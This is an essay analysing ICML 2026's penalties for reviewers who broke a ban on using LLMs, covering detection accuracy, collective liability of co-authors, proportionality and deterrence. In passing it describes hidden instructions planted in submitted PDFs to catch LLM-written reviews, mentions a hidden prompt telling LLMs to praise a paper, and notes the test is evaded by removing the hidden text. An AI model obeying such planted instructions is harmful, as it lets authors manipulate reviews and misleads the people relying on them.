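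The Pangram figure might be too low, because the detector labeled three-quarters of polished reviews as human-written in Saha and colleagues' tests. It could instead be too high, because Pangram's perfect record on human-written reviews comes from texts written in 2017 or earlier, and Rao and colleagues note that people's style may change as they read more LLM-generated text.

Some of the "mixed" reviews may also have been within the rules. Saha and colleagues accepted every change that Grammarly, a writing assistant, suggested to 100 human-written reviews, and Pangram labelled 11 of the edited reviews mixed. Policy A allowed inadvertent LLM use in grammar checkers, but Kim and colleagues counted a review as human-written only if Pangram labelled it fully human.

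Pangram can also be inconsistent on short passages. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram labeled an essay of about 5,000 words entirely human-written, but labeled a section of about 300 words from the same essay entirely AI-written. This is one writer's experience, but a review is much closer in length to the section than to the essay.

However, Pangram was probably detecting real LLM use. Kim and colleagues compared reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to Policy A or Policy B. Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews as human-written under Policy A and 35.4% under Policy B. The ban therefore seems to have reduced LLM use, even though many people broke it. Exactly how many is uncertain, but both the survey and the Pangram analysis suggest that ICML caught a small minority of them.

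### Is it unfair that most violators escaped?

Going by the survey's figures, ICML missed about five reviewers for every one it caught. Those it caught were not necessarily the worst offenders. By the organisers' account, the test tended to find careless people, and a careful reviewer who relied on an LLM just as heavily could have passed. Chance also affected who was caught, because LLMs did not always follow the hidden instructions. Some reviewers may have escaped because they had heard about the test. If that news spread mainly through well-connected research groups, people outside them would have been at a disadvantage. The announcement does not break down the flagged reviewers by seniority, country or institution, so we cannot tell from it whether this happened.

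The usual reply is that incomplete enforcement doesn't wrong the people who are rightly caught. A passenger fined for travelling without a ticket can't get out of the fine by pointing to others the inspector missed, because the fine is for what that passenger did. If organisers could enforce a rule only when they could detect every breach, they could enforce hardly any rules about reviewing, and authors who wanted reviews without LLMs would have no protection.

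ICML also avoided a more serious kind of unfairness, in which officials choose whom to investigate. It ran the same search on every review under Policy A, and says it acted on every match that the human check confirmed. A reviewer who broke the rule therefore has a weak complaint about others who weren't caught.

The reply is less convincing where the unequal treatment came from ICML's own choices. Of the 425 reviewers in the survey who said they were under Policy B, 155 (36.5%) reported using an LLM in at least one way that the policy explicitly banned. The test flagged roughly 1,000 reviews under Policy B, and Kim and colleagues report that ICML took no action on them. ICML had a good reason, since a match did not prove a breach of Policy B. But a reviewer under Policy A could lose a paper for using an LLM to polish a few sentences, while a reviewer under Policy B who broke the rules by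 having an LLM write the whole review faced no penalty if the test flagged it.

ICML also did not treat everyone it caught the same way. It rejected no papers over the 108 flagged reviewers whom no active paper had nominated. The limits of detection cannot justify this difference, because ICML knew what these reviewers had done. It would have to argue that a paper should be lost when a reviewer fails in the duty that came with the nomination. That position is coherent, but it means that two people could do the same thing and only one would lose a paper.

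The reply does not work at all for co-authors, because it depends on the person being rightly caught, and ICML did not catch the co-authors doing anything. If two reviewers broke the rule and ICML caught only one, that reviewer's co-authors lost their paper while the other's kept theirs, even if neither group knew about the breach.

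## Is it fair to reject co-authors' work for one person's reviewing?

Suppose a paper has five authors. Ana, a doctoral student, is the first author. Ben, another student, ran some of the experiments, and Clara, a statistician at a different university, checked the analysis. Professor Diaz supervises both students. Erik, a postdoctoral researcher in Diaz's group, helped design the method and is the paper's reciprocal reviewer. Diaz suggested him for the role, and nobody objected.

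Erik told ICML he was okay with either policy, and ICML put him under Policy A. He writes five of his six reviews himself. He runs out of time for the sixth, so he pastes the paper into a chatbot and submits its answer with a few changes. The review contains both hidden phrases. ICML deletes it and rejects Ana's paper. Erik stays in the reviewer pool and his other five reviews still count, because ICML flagged only one of the six. He also co-authored two other submissions that nominated someone else, and both stay under consideration.

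| Person | What they knew | What they could have done | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Erik was the nominee | Remind him of the rules, or question her supervisor's choice | Her only submission |
| Ben | Erik was the nominee | Much the same as Ana, with even less influence | His first conference paper |
| Clara | One of the authors had to review | Ask who it was before agreeing to the submission | One of several papers |
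| Diaz | Erik's workload and habits | Nominate someone else, or give Erik more time | One of several papers |
| Erik | That he was under Policy A and used a chatbot | Write the review himself, or ask for Policy B | One of three submissions |

Only Erik broke a rule, but Ana loses a larger share of her year's work than he does. ICML's rules allowed all of this to happen. It is unclear how many real cases resembled this one, because ICML has published nothing about the co-authors of the 497 papers.

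### Why hold the co-authors liable?

In their announcement, Agarwal and colleagues justify the rejections by citing the need to protect trust in peer review and the rules reviewers had accepted. They give no separate reason why Ana should lose her paper, though they could have given several.

The argument closest to ICML's rules is that authors owe reviewing, since Agarwal and colleagues expect them to give something back for the reviews they receive. If the five authors share that obligation and nominated Erik to meet it, his failure is the group's failure. And if a review that breaks the rules doesn't meet the obligation, ICML can stop reviewing their paper.

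This works well for any nominee among the 51 reviewers whose reviews ICML deleted entirely. Erik is a harder case because ICML kept five of his reviews. Main-track papers received a little under four on average, so he did more reviewing than Ana's paper used. If two papers had nominated him, they would have used seven or eight reviews between them, and his five would have covered most of those. The other 455 flagged reviewers were in a similar position, because ICML had flagged no more than half of their reviews.

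A defender of ICML could answer that the number of reviews is beside the point because Erik owed honest ones, and that faking a review is worse than failing to submit one. That is a fair criticism of Erik, but it changes the complaint from the group doing too little reviewing to Erik cheating, and the other four didn't cheat.

Another argument is that the authors nominated Erik, and people who choose someone to act for them often have to answer for what that person does. In *Collective Responsibility*, a survey of group punishment, the economist Thomas Miceli (2013) explains that an employer may have to pay for harm an employee causes, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule can prevent harm because the employer can watch the employee and pass the penalty on.

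An employer can also train, supervise and dismiss people. Ana and her colleagues had little such control over Erik's reviewing, especially after the deadline for correcting nominations. Some groups had no choice of nominee. If Erik had been the only qualified and available author, ICML would have required the group to nominate him.

Miceli also describes a Roman rule that gave the innocent party a way out. The head of a household was liable for wrongs his sons or slaves committed, but he could hand over the wrongdoer instead of paying the damages. Ana couldn't do the equivalent by taking Erik's name off the paper. ICML had closed the author lists in January, and its ethics page requires authors to be "exactly those individuals who made a significant contribution to the research". Erik had made such a contribution, so removing him would have misrepresented who did the work.

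One of ICML's better arguments is that it could not accept the paper without also giving Erik a publication at the conference whose reviewing rules he had broken. If ICML spared every paper with innocent co-authors, reviewers who broke the rules would be safer the more co-authors they had. A professor who used a chatbot could keep a paper because a student's name was also on it, while a reviewer who worked alone would lose a paper for doing the same.

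However, ICML didn't apply this principle consistently. It left Erik's other two papers under consideration, so he can still publish if either is accepted. The published rules allowed ICML to reject all three. Choosing the narrower penalty was probably right because it spared many more co-authors, but it also let people who broke the rule publish at ICML that year if their other papers were accepted.

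Another argument for rejecting the papers is deterrence. Zhong (2026) argues in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, a position paper published at ICML 2026, that people who review only because a conference requires it care most about their own current and future submissions. A penalty that doesn't affect those submissions gives the organisers little leverage. Zhong points to CVPR, a large computer vision conference, which in 2025 rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had been highly irresponsible reviewers.

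The premise is plausible, although Zhong offers no experimental evidence for it and also considers desk rejection too blunt for most bad reviewing. It justifies a penalty that reaches Erik's submissions, but it doesn't show that Ana's loss, a side effect of writing the paper with Erik, does any good. A ban on Erik's future submissions would also threaten something he cares about, though it could affect his future co-authors.

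It is also unclear how well the threat worked. Despite the warning on the review form, more than a fifth of the Policy A reviewers whom Kim and colleagues surveyed said they had used an LLM. But most of them made that choice before anyone had seen ICML carry out the threat. Zhong notes that until very recently most machine learning conferences did not penalise irresponsible reviewers, so many people may not have taken the warning seriously. How ICML's reviewers behave in 2027 will be better evidence.

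The argument from influence applies mainly to Diaz. A group leader often decides who reviews, how much other work they have that month and what the group treats as normal. ICML had already warned group leaders that ignorance might not protect them from other kinds of rejection. There is also some theoretical support for pressuring leaders this way. In *Deterrence of Orchestrated Cheating*, Leshem and Wickelgren (2023) built a model inspired by the Russian state doping scandal, in which a leader can make cheating harder to detect. In their model, punishing the whole group can deter the leader from organising the cheating.

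That would fit a professor who told a laboratory to have chatbots write its reviews and showed everyone how to remove the hidden text. Nothing ICML has published suggests this happened. The model's group penalty also applies only after the authorities have caught a certain number of members cheating, whereas ICML rejected papers over one author's single review.

### What could the co-authors have done?

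The simplest objection to the penalty is that Ana, Ben and Clara did nothing wrong. In 1948, the philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because he thought people can be guilty only of their own conduct (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, 2005). Most later critics use milder language but share his worry about blaming people for harm they did not directly cause.

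ICML's defenders can accept this because they don't have to claim that Ana is guilty. Hannah Arendt, replying to the philosopher Joel Feinberg in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), agreed with him that a person can be liable for something they have not done, and that there is still "no such thing as vicarious guilt". Parents who pay for a window their child broke are liable in this sense, without being guilty of breaking it.

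Some co-authors may also deserve part of the blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes the philosopher Larry May's argument that people share responsibility for harm when their attitudes help create a climate that encourages it. If everyone in Diaz's group joked about letting chatbots do their reviews, Erik was not solely responsible for his choice. But ICML did not investigate how research groups behaved, and it rejected papers from careful and careless groups alike.

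If guilt isn't needed, much depends on whether the co-authors had a reasonable chance of preventing the breach. They had little chance once reviewing began. Ana could have asked Erik which policy he was under, since nothing on ICML's policy page stops a reviewer from telling a colleague. But to check that he was following it, she would also have needed to see his reviews and the papers. ICML requires reviewers to keep all information about the submissions confidential, so Erik would have broken another rule by showing her.

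Reading the reviews might not have helped Ana anyway. She didn't know the two hidden phrases, so she would have had to judge from the writing, which is unreliable even with a commercial detector. She could have asked Erik whether he had used an LLM, but he had already answered that question falsely on ICML's review form.

The remaining option for Ana's group was to talk in advance. They could have discussed who had time to review, reminded Erik which tools Policy A ruled out, and agreed that he would ask for help if he fell behind. This could have helped, because the hidden-phrase test was best at catching careless people, and some of them would have listened to a colleague who reminded them that five careers were involved. A conversation would have done much less to stop someone who had decided to take the risk and say nothing.

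The penalty also gave co-authors a reason to hide what they knew. Suppose Erik mentions in early March that a chatbot wrote one of his reviews. ICML's ethics page asks anyone who suspects unethical conduct to report it, but if Ana reports him, ICML may reject her own paper. If she says nothing, the paper will probably escape rejection, since ICML seems to have missed most breaches. Her best option is to persuade Erik to rewrite the review before the deadline, which would be good for everyone. If he refuses or the deadline has passed, she has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

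Dillbary (2021), in *The Case Against Collective Liability*, warns that group liability can lead people who know who the culprit is to keep quiet or lie. Miceli reports a related point from Jennifer Arlen's work on company law, that a company liable for its employees' crimes may avoid looking for such crimes because an investigation could increase the amount it has to pay.

Ana and Ben had less control over the nomination than Diaz did. A student can suggest that a postdoc is too busy or too careless to review, but that means criticising a senior colleague to the person who supervises them both. There is no public data on how research groups choose their nominees, so it is hard to know how often students have any say. Where they have none, it is more accurate to say that Diaz chose Erik than that the authors did. Students are also likely to have fewer other papers to fall back on, though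 how much a rejection harms them is a separate question.

Co-authors could still have refused to submit the paper. But that is a lot to expect of Ana, who would have had to give up the chance to publish at ICML because of something her colleague might do later.

### Was it a penalty or the loss of a benefit?

ICML could say that it never punished Ana. Nobody has a right to an ICML review. The conference offers reviews on certain conditions, including that the nominated author follows the reviewing rules, and the offer ended when Erik broke those rules. If three people rent a flat together and one stops paying, the landlord may in many places be able to evict all three, and most people would not call this a punishment for the two who paid.

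The pattern of rejections fits this account well. ICML left Erik's other two papers alone, and it rejected no papers over the 108 flagged reviewers whom no active paper had nominated. Both decisions would have been odd if ICML had only wanted to punish the people it caught, but they make sense if each rejection ended an exchange between ICML and one particular paper.

ICML's language makes the rejections sound more like punishment than like a landlord evicting tenants over unpaid rent. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that conferences must respond by "taking disciplinary action against those who break the rules", and they hoped that strong action would remind researchers to protect their trust in each other. Discipline and public reminders are typical purposes of punishment, whereas a landlord who evicts tenants usually isn't trying to influence anyone else's behavior.

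Calling the rejection a withdrawn benefit lowers the standard ICML has to meet. It would be outrageous to fine Ana for Erik's conduct or record her as having broken the rules, and ICML announced no such measures against co-authors. But withdrawing a benefit can also be unfair. A school could not justify cancelling a pupil's scholarship because her brother had cheated in an exam just by saying that scholarships are optional.

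The philosopher Erin Kelly (2018) takes a similar middle position in *Reparative Justice*. She argues that people can owe a share of the burden of repairing injustice without being culpable enough to blame, but she still thinks they must meet some threshold of fault. Diaz might meet such a threshold if he nominated someone he knew to be unreliable, but it is difficult to see how Ana would. Kelly is writing about much more serious matters than conference papers, so her view doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that holding co-authors responsible requires some fault on their part, even if it falls short of guilt.

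When one tenant in the flat stops paying, the others can normally find out and cover the missing rent. Ana had no way of knowing that Erik had failed until the rejection arrived, and Agarwal and colleagues mention no opportunity for another author to write a replacement review. If ICML had given the group a few days to do so, it would have been much more convincing to say that it had withdrawn a benefit because the group had not met the conditions.

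### How does this differ from misconduct inside a paper?

Conferences already reject whole papers because of one author's misconduct, and often nobody objects. If Ben had invented the experimental results, ICML would have been right to reject the paper even though Ana believed they were real. If Erik had hidden a message in the PDF telling LLMs to praise the paper, ICML could have rejected it under the ethics page whether or not the other authors knew. It might seem inconsistent to accept those rejections and object to the ones in March.

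But there is good reason to reject a paper with invented results no matter who is to blame, because its conclusions are unreliable and publishing them would mislead readers. The same is true of a paper whose results are ruined by an honest mistake, even though nobody deserves to be punished for it. Similarly, a hidden message could distort the reviews of the paper that contains it. Erik's chatbot review, by contrast, affected neither the quality of Ana's paper nor the reviews of it. The submission that needed protection was the one Erik was reviewing, and ICML protected it by deleting his review.

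Co-authors also have a better chance of discovering misconduct in their own paper than in each other's reviews. Before approving the final version, Ana could read the whole manuscript, search the PDF for hidden text and ask Ben for his raw data, but nobody gave her Erik's reviews to approve.

This second difference is easy to exaggerate. Clara might not know enough about machine learning to recognise invented results, and skilled fraud can deceive even experts. But she had the paper in front of her, so she could ask questions about it and refuse to put her name to it if the answers were unsatisfactory. Co-authors who can't detect a fraud may still be unlucky when ICML rejects their paper, but the rejection protects readers from the fraud.

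ICML could point out that it desk-rejects many papers for reasons unrelated to scientific merit, and can reject even a brilliant paper for being a page too long. That rule is harsh, but the problem is in the submission, and any of the authors can count the pages. ICML also needs all papers to follow the same limits so that reviewers can compare them fairly. But ICML had no complaint about Ana's paper itself.

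ICML's rule on cascading desk rejections has the same weakness as the March penalty. Suppose Diaz is a co-author of a paper in which someone else has hidden a prompt. ICML could then reject Ana's unrelated paper because Diaz's name is on both. Ana's paper contains no prompt, and she may never have heard of the person who hid one in the other paper. Anyone who objects to rejecting Ana's paper over Erik's review should probably object to this rule too.

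### When does it make sense to punish a group?

Philosophers, lawyers and economists have studied collective sanctions, which penalize members of a group for what one member did. They mostly agree that these sanctions are hard to justify in general but can make sense in particular circumstances, which are only partly present at ICML.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feinberg argued that people may willingly accept liability for each other out of solidarity, when each person's well-being depends on everyone else's and they feel strong loyalty. The encyclopedia gives the example of clans in harsh environments, where a whole family may accept punishment for what one relative did because its members could not survive alone. Miceli adds that Feinberg did not consider individual responsibility "an eternal law of reason". Feinberg thought the conditions that once made group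 liability reasonable had become rare.

Ana and her co-authors had a common interest, since their paper would succeed or fail for all of them. Authors also share credit for work they didn't personally do. Clara gets a publication partly because Erik designed a good method, and it is reasonable to ask why she should share his successes but none of his failures. This is probably the best argument from solidarity. But the authors agreed to share only the research, and Clara gets no credit for Erik's reviewing when he does it well. She joined the project for one analysis and may never have met him, whereas members of Feinberg's clans had much more in common than one paper.

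If Erik cared about what would happen to Ana, that could also have stopped him from using the chatbot. This is one of the few ways that harm to innocent people could deter him more than harm to himself, but only if he thought about her at the time. The statement on the review form mentioned only the desk rejection of "my own submissions", although it would have been easy to add a few words about co-authors.

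The law professor Daryl Levinson gave a more practical justification in *Collective Sanctions* (2003), which Chapkovski quotes in *Strike one hundred to educate one* (2021). Levinson argued that an authority might punish group members even if they are not to blame, because they are well placed to find the person responsible and keep that person in check, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to do it.

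Most of this argument fails in Erik's case. ICML had already identified him without Ana's help, and confidentiality prevented her from monitoring him. The group did have some control over his behaviour, mainly through choosing whom to nominate and through any conversation they could have had with him beforehand. Real cases of group punishment often fit the theory badly. Adriaan Lanni's *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* concludes that modern explanations of this kind account for only a small subset of the group punishments used there.

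Economists have explained more precisely why it matters whether the authorities know who did it. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, start with one unidentified offender in a group of *n* people. The authorities can look for the offender and punish one suspect, or punish everyone. Punishing everyone ensures that the offender is punished and saves the cost of an investigation, but it also harms *n* − 1 innocent people.

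In a simplified version that Miceli published later, *B* is the benefit of punishing the real offender, *k* is the harm done by punishing one innocent person, *p* is the chance that the suspect is guilty and *c* is the cost of the investigation. The net benefits are:

- punishing one suspect: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*k* − *c*
- punishing the whole group: *B* − (*n* − 1)*k*

Suppose ICML had known only that one of the five authors broke the rule. To use made-up numbers, let the benefit of punishing the right person be 10 and the harm of punishing an innocent one be 1, leaving out the burden of the investigation for now.

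| What ICML does | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes one author at random | (10 × 1/5) − (1 × 4/5) | 1.2 |
| Punishes all five authors | 10 − (4 × 1) | 6 |
| Identifies Erik and punishes only him | 10 | 10 |

If ICML didn't know which author was responsible, punishing all five would be better than picking one at random. Once it knows that Erik was responsible, harming the other four brings no benefit in the model. Accounting for the work of investigating doesn't change this at ICML, because it found the paper by identifying the reviewer. It had to run the test whether it punished one author or all five.

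Miceli and Segerson reach a similar result for deterrence. If the authorities can choose how much to invest in finding the offender, punishing the individual always works better. Punishing the group can be better only when the aim is to fit the punishment to a past offence and the authorities are bad at finding out who committed it. ICML's test missed most of the people who used LLMs, but that doesn't support group punishment, because ICML knew who had submitted each review the test caught and couldn't tell which papers were involved in the cases it missed.

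ICML's best reply is that punishing Erik alone would be less effective than the model assumes. If Zhong is right, a penalty that spares Erik's paper would be much weaker. Suppose its benefit is 5 instead of 10. Rejecting the paper, with a net benefit of 6, is then better. But if the harm to each innocent co-author is 2 instead of 1, the net benefit of rejecting the paper falls to 2, and sparing it is better again. The disagreement therefore depends on how much weaker the other available penalties would be and how much weight ICML should give to harming people like Ana, neither of which anyone has measured.

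There is a little experimental evidence on whether group punishment changes behaviour. Chapkovski divided participants into groups of three and gave each person 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds. They chose how many to put into a common project and kept the rest. Each round, a computer had a one in three chance of checking the contributions. In some groups, only members who had put in too little lost money, while in others all three lost money if anyone had. Some participants could also pay to punish each other.

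Group punishment didn't increase cooperation overall. When participants could punish each other, cooperation was lower under group punishment than under individual punishment, the opposite of what Levinson's argument would predict. A large majority thought group punishment was unfair. However, people caught under group punishment tended to cooperate more afterwards, at least for a short time, while people caught under individual punishment cooperated less. ICML could take some encouragement from that result.

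The participants were anonymous and played for small amounts of money. Co-authors who know each other and have spent a year on a paper might respond differently, because they have more reason to care about what happens to each other and more to lose. But Ana had far fewer ways to influence Erik than the participants who could take tokens from someone in their group.

The penalty could still be useful in future years. After March 2026, research groups have a good reason to nominate people who have time to review and to check that they understand the rules, which would be of some benefit to the authors whose papers they review. But the senior author is usually best placed to do this, because they choose the nominee and decide how much other work the nominee has. The arguments for liability are therefore much stronger for Diaz than for Ana, Ben or Clara, but the five shared only one paper, so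 ICML could not reject it for Diaz without also rejecting it for the students.

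## Was losing a paper proportionate to the breach?

A penalty can be too harsh even when it falls only on the person who broke the rule. Leaving the co-authors aside for now, was using an LLM under Policy A serious enough for a reviewer to lose a paper?

### How serious was the breach?

The reviewer broke a promise, and usually repeated it afterwards on the review form. That is wrong whatever they used the LLM for. But ICML let Policy B reviewers polish their text with a chatbot, so it did not regard this use as harmful in itself. A Policy A reviewer who did the same was cheating in a fairly mild way, like a student who uses a calculator in an exam that bans them while students in the next room are allowed to use theirs.

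The breach was worse if the paper's authors had refused to let reviewers put it into an LLM. ICML has not said how many of the 795 flagged reviews were of such papers, but its totals allow a rough estimate. Authors required Policy A for 7,041 main-track papers. At 3.8 reviews each, those papers received about 26,700 reviews, half of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. The other half were of papers whose authors had allowed Policy B, since ICML's matching rules let Policy A reviewers take those too. If reviewers broke the rule equally often on both kinds of paper, about 400 of the flagged reviews went against the authors' stated wishes.

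The remaining papers' authors had consented only to limited LLM use. Under Policy B, reviewers could use only LLM services that don't train on the paper and that limit how long they keep it, and they couldn't have an LLM judge the paper. A reviewer who pasted in a PDF and copied out the resulting review would therefore have broken Policy B too. A Policy A reviewer also couldn't assume that the authors wouldn't mind, because ICML showed a paper's policy only to its authors.

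Nobody knows how many papers went to services that might train on them. In Kim and colleagues' survey, ChatGPT made up 53.1% of the tools that LLM-using reviewers named. Where reviewers gave the type of account, 59.2% of the tools were standard versions and 16.2% were enterprise or university-licensed. A standard account can meet ICML's privacy conditions if the user opts out of training, but the researchers could not tell from the answers who had opted out. The March announcement mentions no leak of an unpublished paper.

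In December, Agarwal and colleagues said the organisers' "top priority" was that reviewers should not hand over the evaluation of papers or the writing of reviews to LLMs. On the form that area chairs used to rate reviews, a review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated" earned the lowest mark, 0. So did a short, dismissive review, or a generic one that could apply to any paper. A reviewer who wrote a short, dismissive review without AI may have served the authors just as badly, but the March rejections did not cover such reviews.

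Human reviewers are also less reliable than one might assume from the rule. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a paper, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could identify certain flaws. ICML therefore needed evidence before assuming that LLM use made reviews worse, though this doesn't excuse a reviewer who promised to read the paper unaided.

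### Did the choice of policy change which papers got in?

ICML's own experiment provides some evidence. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors allowed Policy B, switched 1,686 of them to Policy A, and left the other 15,191 under B. Because they picked the 1,686 at random, a clear difference in results between the two groups would probably be due to the policy.

| Average result | Switched to Policy A | Left under Policy B |
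|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences in acceptance and scores were small enough to be due to chance. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. About half of that advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length, so area chairs may partly have been rewarding longer reviews.

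Papers left under Policy B could still have some Policy A reviewers, which makes the comparison less clear. To address this, a second experiment took reviewers who had accepted either policy and whose papers all allowed B, and randomly assigned 1,008 of them to A and 912 to B. The researchers then compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group. The scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Policy B reviews were 199 characters longer, and area chairs' ratings did not differ.

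It is therefore hard to argue that Policy B, which allowed limited LLM use, distorted ICML's decisions overall. If reviewers under Policy A broke the ban mostly by polishing their text or asking a chatbot to explain a concept, they probably did little damage to the results.

The experiment is much less informative about reviews that an LLM wrote outright, because both policies that Kim and colleagues compared prohibited them. Many reviewers in both groups also broke their rules, which makes any effect of LLM use harder to see. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written was only about 13 percentage points higher under A than under B. If LLM involvement raised a review's score by half a point, that gap would make the average score only about 0.065 points higher under B, within the experiment's margin of error.

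The gap in LLM use may be larger, since 91.5% of survey respondents under Policy B reported using an LLM, compared with 22.5% under Policy A. With a gap that wide, the experiment would rule out an average effect of much more than a tenth of a point. How large an effect it can actually rule out depends on which measure of LLM use is more accurate, and on whether heavy use affects scores differently from light use.

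ICML had also deleted the flagged Policy A reviews before it made its decisions, so the decisions can't show how much harm those reviews would have done if nobody had caught them. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If an LLM makes one reviewer too generous and another too harsh, the acceptance rate may stay the same while the wrong paper gets in.

None of this affects the complaint about consent. If a patient tells a hospital that no students may watch her operation and a surgeon lets one in anyway, the surgeon has wronged her, however well the operation goes. Authors who required Policy A were likewise entitled to the kind of review they had asked for, even if another kind would have produced the same score.

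It would be unfair to blame the organisers for ignoring these results in March, because the experiment ran until ICML sent out its decisions on 30 April. But the results weaken the case for treating every future use of an LLM as a serious threat to the conference's decisions.

### What did a rejected paper cost?

The authors could still submit their desk-rejected papers elsewhere, whereas a retraction withdraws a paper that has already been published. The March announcement doesn't name them, and they learned of the rejection six weeks before ICML sent out its ordinary decisions. One obvious alternative was NeurIPS in December, where an accepted paper would appear about five months later than at ICML.

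Five months can matter a lot in machine learning, where another group may publish a similar result first. Authors can reduce that risk by posting the paper online, but this doesn't replace a peer-reviewed publication on a job application. They also have to go through another round of reviewing, and different reviewers might reject a paper that ICML would have accepted.

If the 497 rejected papers were average, ICML would have accepted about 132 of them (26.6%) and turned down the other 365 anyway. They may have been worse than average, because careless reviewers might also write weaker papers, or better, because each had at least one author experienced enough to review, which was not true of all submissions. ICML would have accepted 99 of them at a rate of 20%, or 174 at 35%. It could improve on this estimate, because some of the papers already had a full set of reviews, but it has not published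 their scores.

The penalty was therefore much larger for better papers, although a paper's quality had nothing to do with the reviewer's breach. If ICML would have rejected a paper in April anyway, its authors lost mainly the chance to answer the reviewers and improve their work. If the paper was strong, they lost a publication, and perhaps a prominent one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a little over 2% of papers became spotlights, a distinction above ordinary acceptance. At that rate, about ten of the 497 would have been spotlights.

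Rejecting the papers also meant discarding other reviewers' work. The total would be nearly 1,900 reviews if all 497 papers already had a full set, but only some did, so the true number is smaller. Many of those reviews were presumably honest. Each resubmitted paper will need several more reviews from a field that is already short of reviewers' time. ICML didn't say in its announcement whether the rejected authors received the reviews already written for their papers, which would at least have preserved some of that work.

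There is no good evidence about what happened to the authors afterwards. ICML has published no follow-up on the 497 papers, and a search found no documented effects on students' degrees, job applications or later submissions. Mao, who was area chair for one of the papers, does not discuss its authors. The July survey had no question about losing a paper. Some students may well have suffered a serious setback, but how many is unknown.

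### Did worse breaches bring heavier penalties?

The penalties were mostly not proportionate to the breach. The number of papers a reviewer lost depended on how many active papers had that person as their nominated reviewer. The examples below apply ICML's rules to people with six reviews each.

| Flagged reviews | Active papers that nominated the reviewer | Papers rejected | Removed as a reviewer? |
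|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 of 6 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The person in the second row lost two papers over one review, while the person in the last row had an LLM involved in every review and lost none. Cases like the last one may be rare among the 108 flagged reviewers whose LLM use led to no rejections.

Many reviewers had only one flagged review. ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, so at least 217 people must have had exactly one. Even if that group included all 108 reviewers without a nomination, at least 109 others lost one or two papers over a single flagged review. The real number is probably higher, because some people had three or more flagged reviews.

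Many reviewers with one flagged review had probably used an LLM less, or at least less carelessly, than those with five or six. A defender of ICML might reply that one flagged review could be a sign of many breaches, since the test misses some. But people who copied all six reviews straight from a chatbot would usually have been caught more than once. If the hidden instruction works 80% of the time, independently for each paper, the chance of exactly one match in six is about 1 in 650. The chance is higher if the reviewer edited the output, or used a chatbot on which the instruction often failed.

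A single threshold has some advantages. Judging the quality of 795 reviews and the motives behind them would have been difficult in the middle of the reviewing period, and a simple rule leaves less room for favouritism. But the organisers did have a rough measure of seriousness, the share of a person's reviews that they had flagged. They used it to decide whom to remove from the reviewer pool, but not for the more damaging penalty of rejecting papers.

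Zhong argues that desk rejection is so harsh that conferences should reserve it for extreme, verifiable violations. ICML's evidence is more than enough to verify the violations, but one flagged review doesn't show that a violation was extreme. CVPR set a higher bar in 2025, when it rejected 19 papers over reviewers who had abandoned their reviewing or submitted "egregiously low-quality reviews", some of them LLM-generated. If ICML's rejected papers were average, its penalty prevented about seven times as many acceptances as CVPR's, though the conferences differ in size.

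Losing a paper seems a fair penalty for a reviewer who promised not to use an LLM and then had one write most of their reviews. Other researchers' careers depended on those reviews, and the reviewer gave them almost no attention. The penalty is much harder to defend for someone who wrote five reviews unaided and used an LLM only for the sixth, particularly if that person lost two papers. ICML penalized the second reviewer as heavily as the first, or more heavily.

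### Did protecting trust require a strong response?

ICML's stated reason for the penalty was trust, which Agarwal and colleagues called "the thing we must protect most actively". It did not base the penalty on a claim that the flagged reviews had led to bad decisions. The experiment's findings don't undermine ICML's reason, since people can lose trust in reviewing even if the average score stays the same.

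A mild response might have been inadequate. Reviewers work in private, so authors who asked for a review without LLMs have little but the reviewer's word that they got one. If ICML had found hundreds of false assurances and only deleted the reviews, many authors would reasonably have concluded that the assurance meant nothing, and reviewers who had done the extra work of keeping to the ban might have felt foolish.

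But the argument supports a response that people notice and take seriously, though not necessarily the one ICML chose. Trust in the organisers matters too, and authors may lose it if they think a penalty is arbitrary. In December, the organisers hoped the two policies would create a "more collaborative and less adversarial" environment, and rejecting papers over single reviews does not obviously help with that.

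ICML could also have more directly helped the authors whose trust the reviewers had broken. It removed the offending reviews, which was important. The announcement says that the organisers contacted the affected area chairs and senior area chairs, but it doesn't mention telling the authors, who had the strongest claim to know, that a reviewer had given their unpublished paper to an LLM.

### Is there evidence of deterrence?

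The penalty came too late to prevent most breaches in 2026, because ICML announced the rejections six days after reviews were due. Any deterrent effect would mainly appear at later conferences.

The low chance of being caught helps to explain why organisers might want a severe penalty. The survey suggests that ICML caught roughly 17% of the reviewers who broke the ban. For a reviewer nominated for one average paper, with a 26.6% chance of acceptance, using an LLM therefore carried about a 4.5% risk of losing a publication. Meanwhile, 76.3% of the LLM users in the survey said that it saved them time. At the same rate of detection, a much lighter penalty would have given an overworked reviewer very little reason to obey the ban.

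The calculation is uncomfortable because it means ICML punishes the few people it catches more harshly to make up for the many it misses. It also holds only if reviewers can't change their chance of being caught, but they can. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the test is easy to get around once people know about it. Some survey respondents praised it but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could avoid the hidden instructions. After March, a reviewer who wants to use a chatbot might follow the rule, or might remove the hidden text first.

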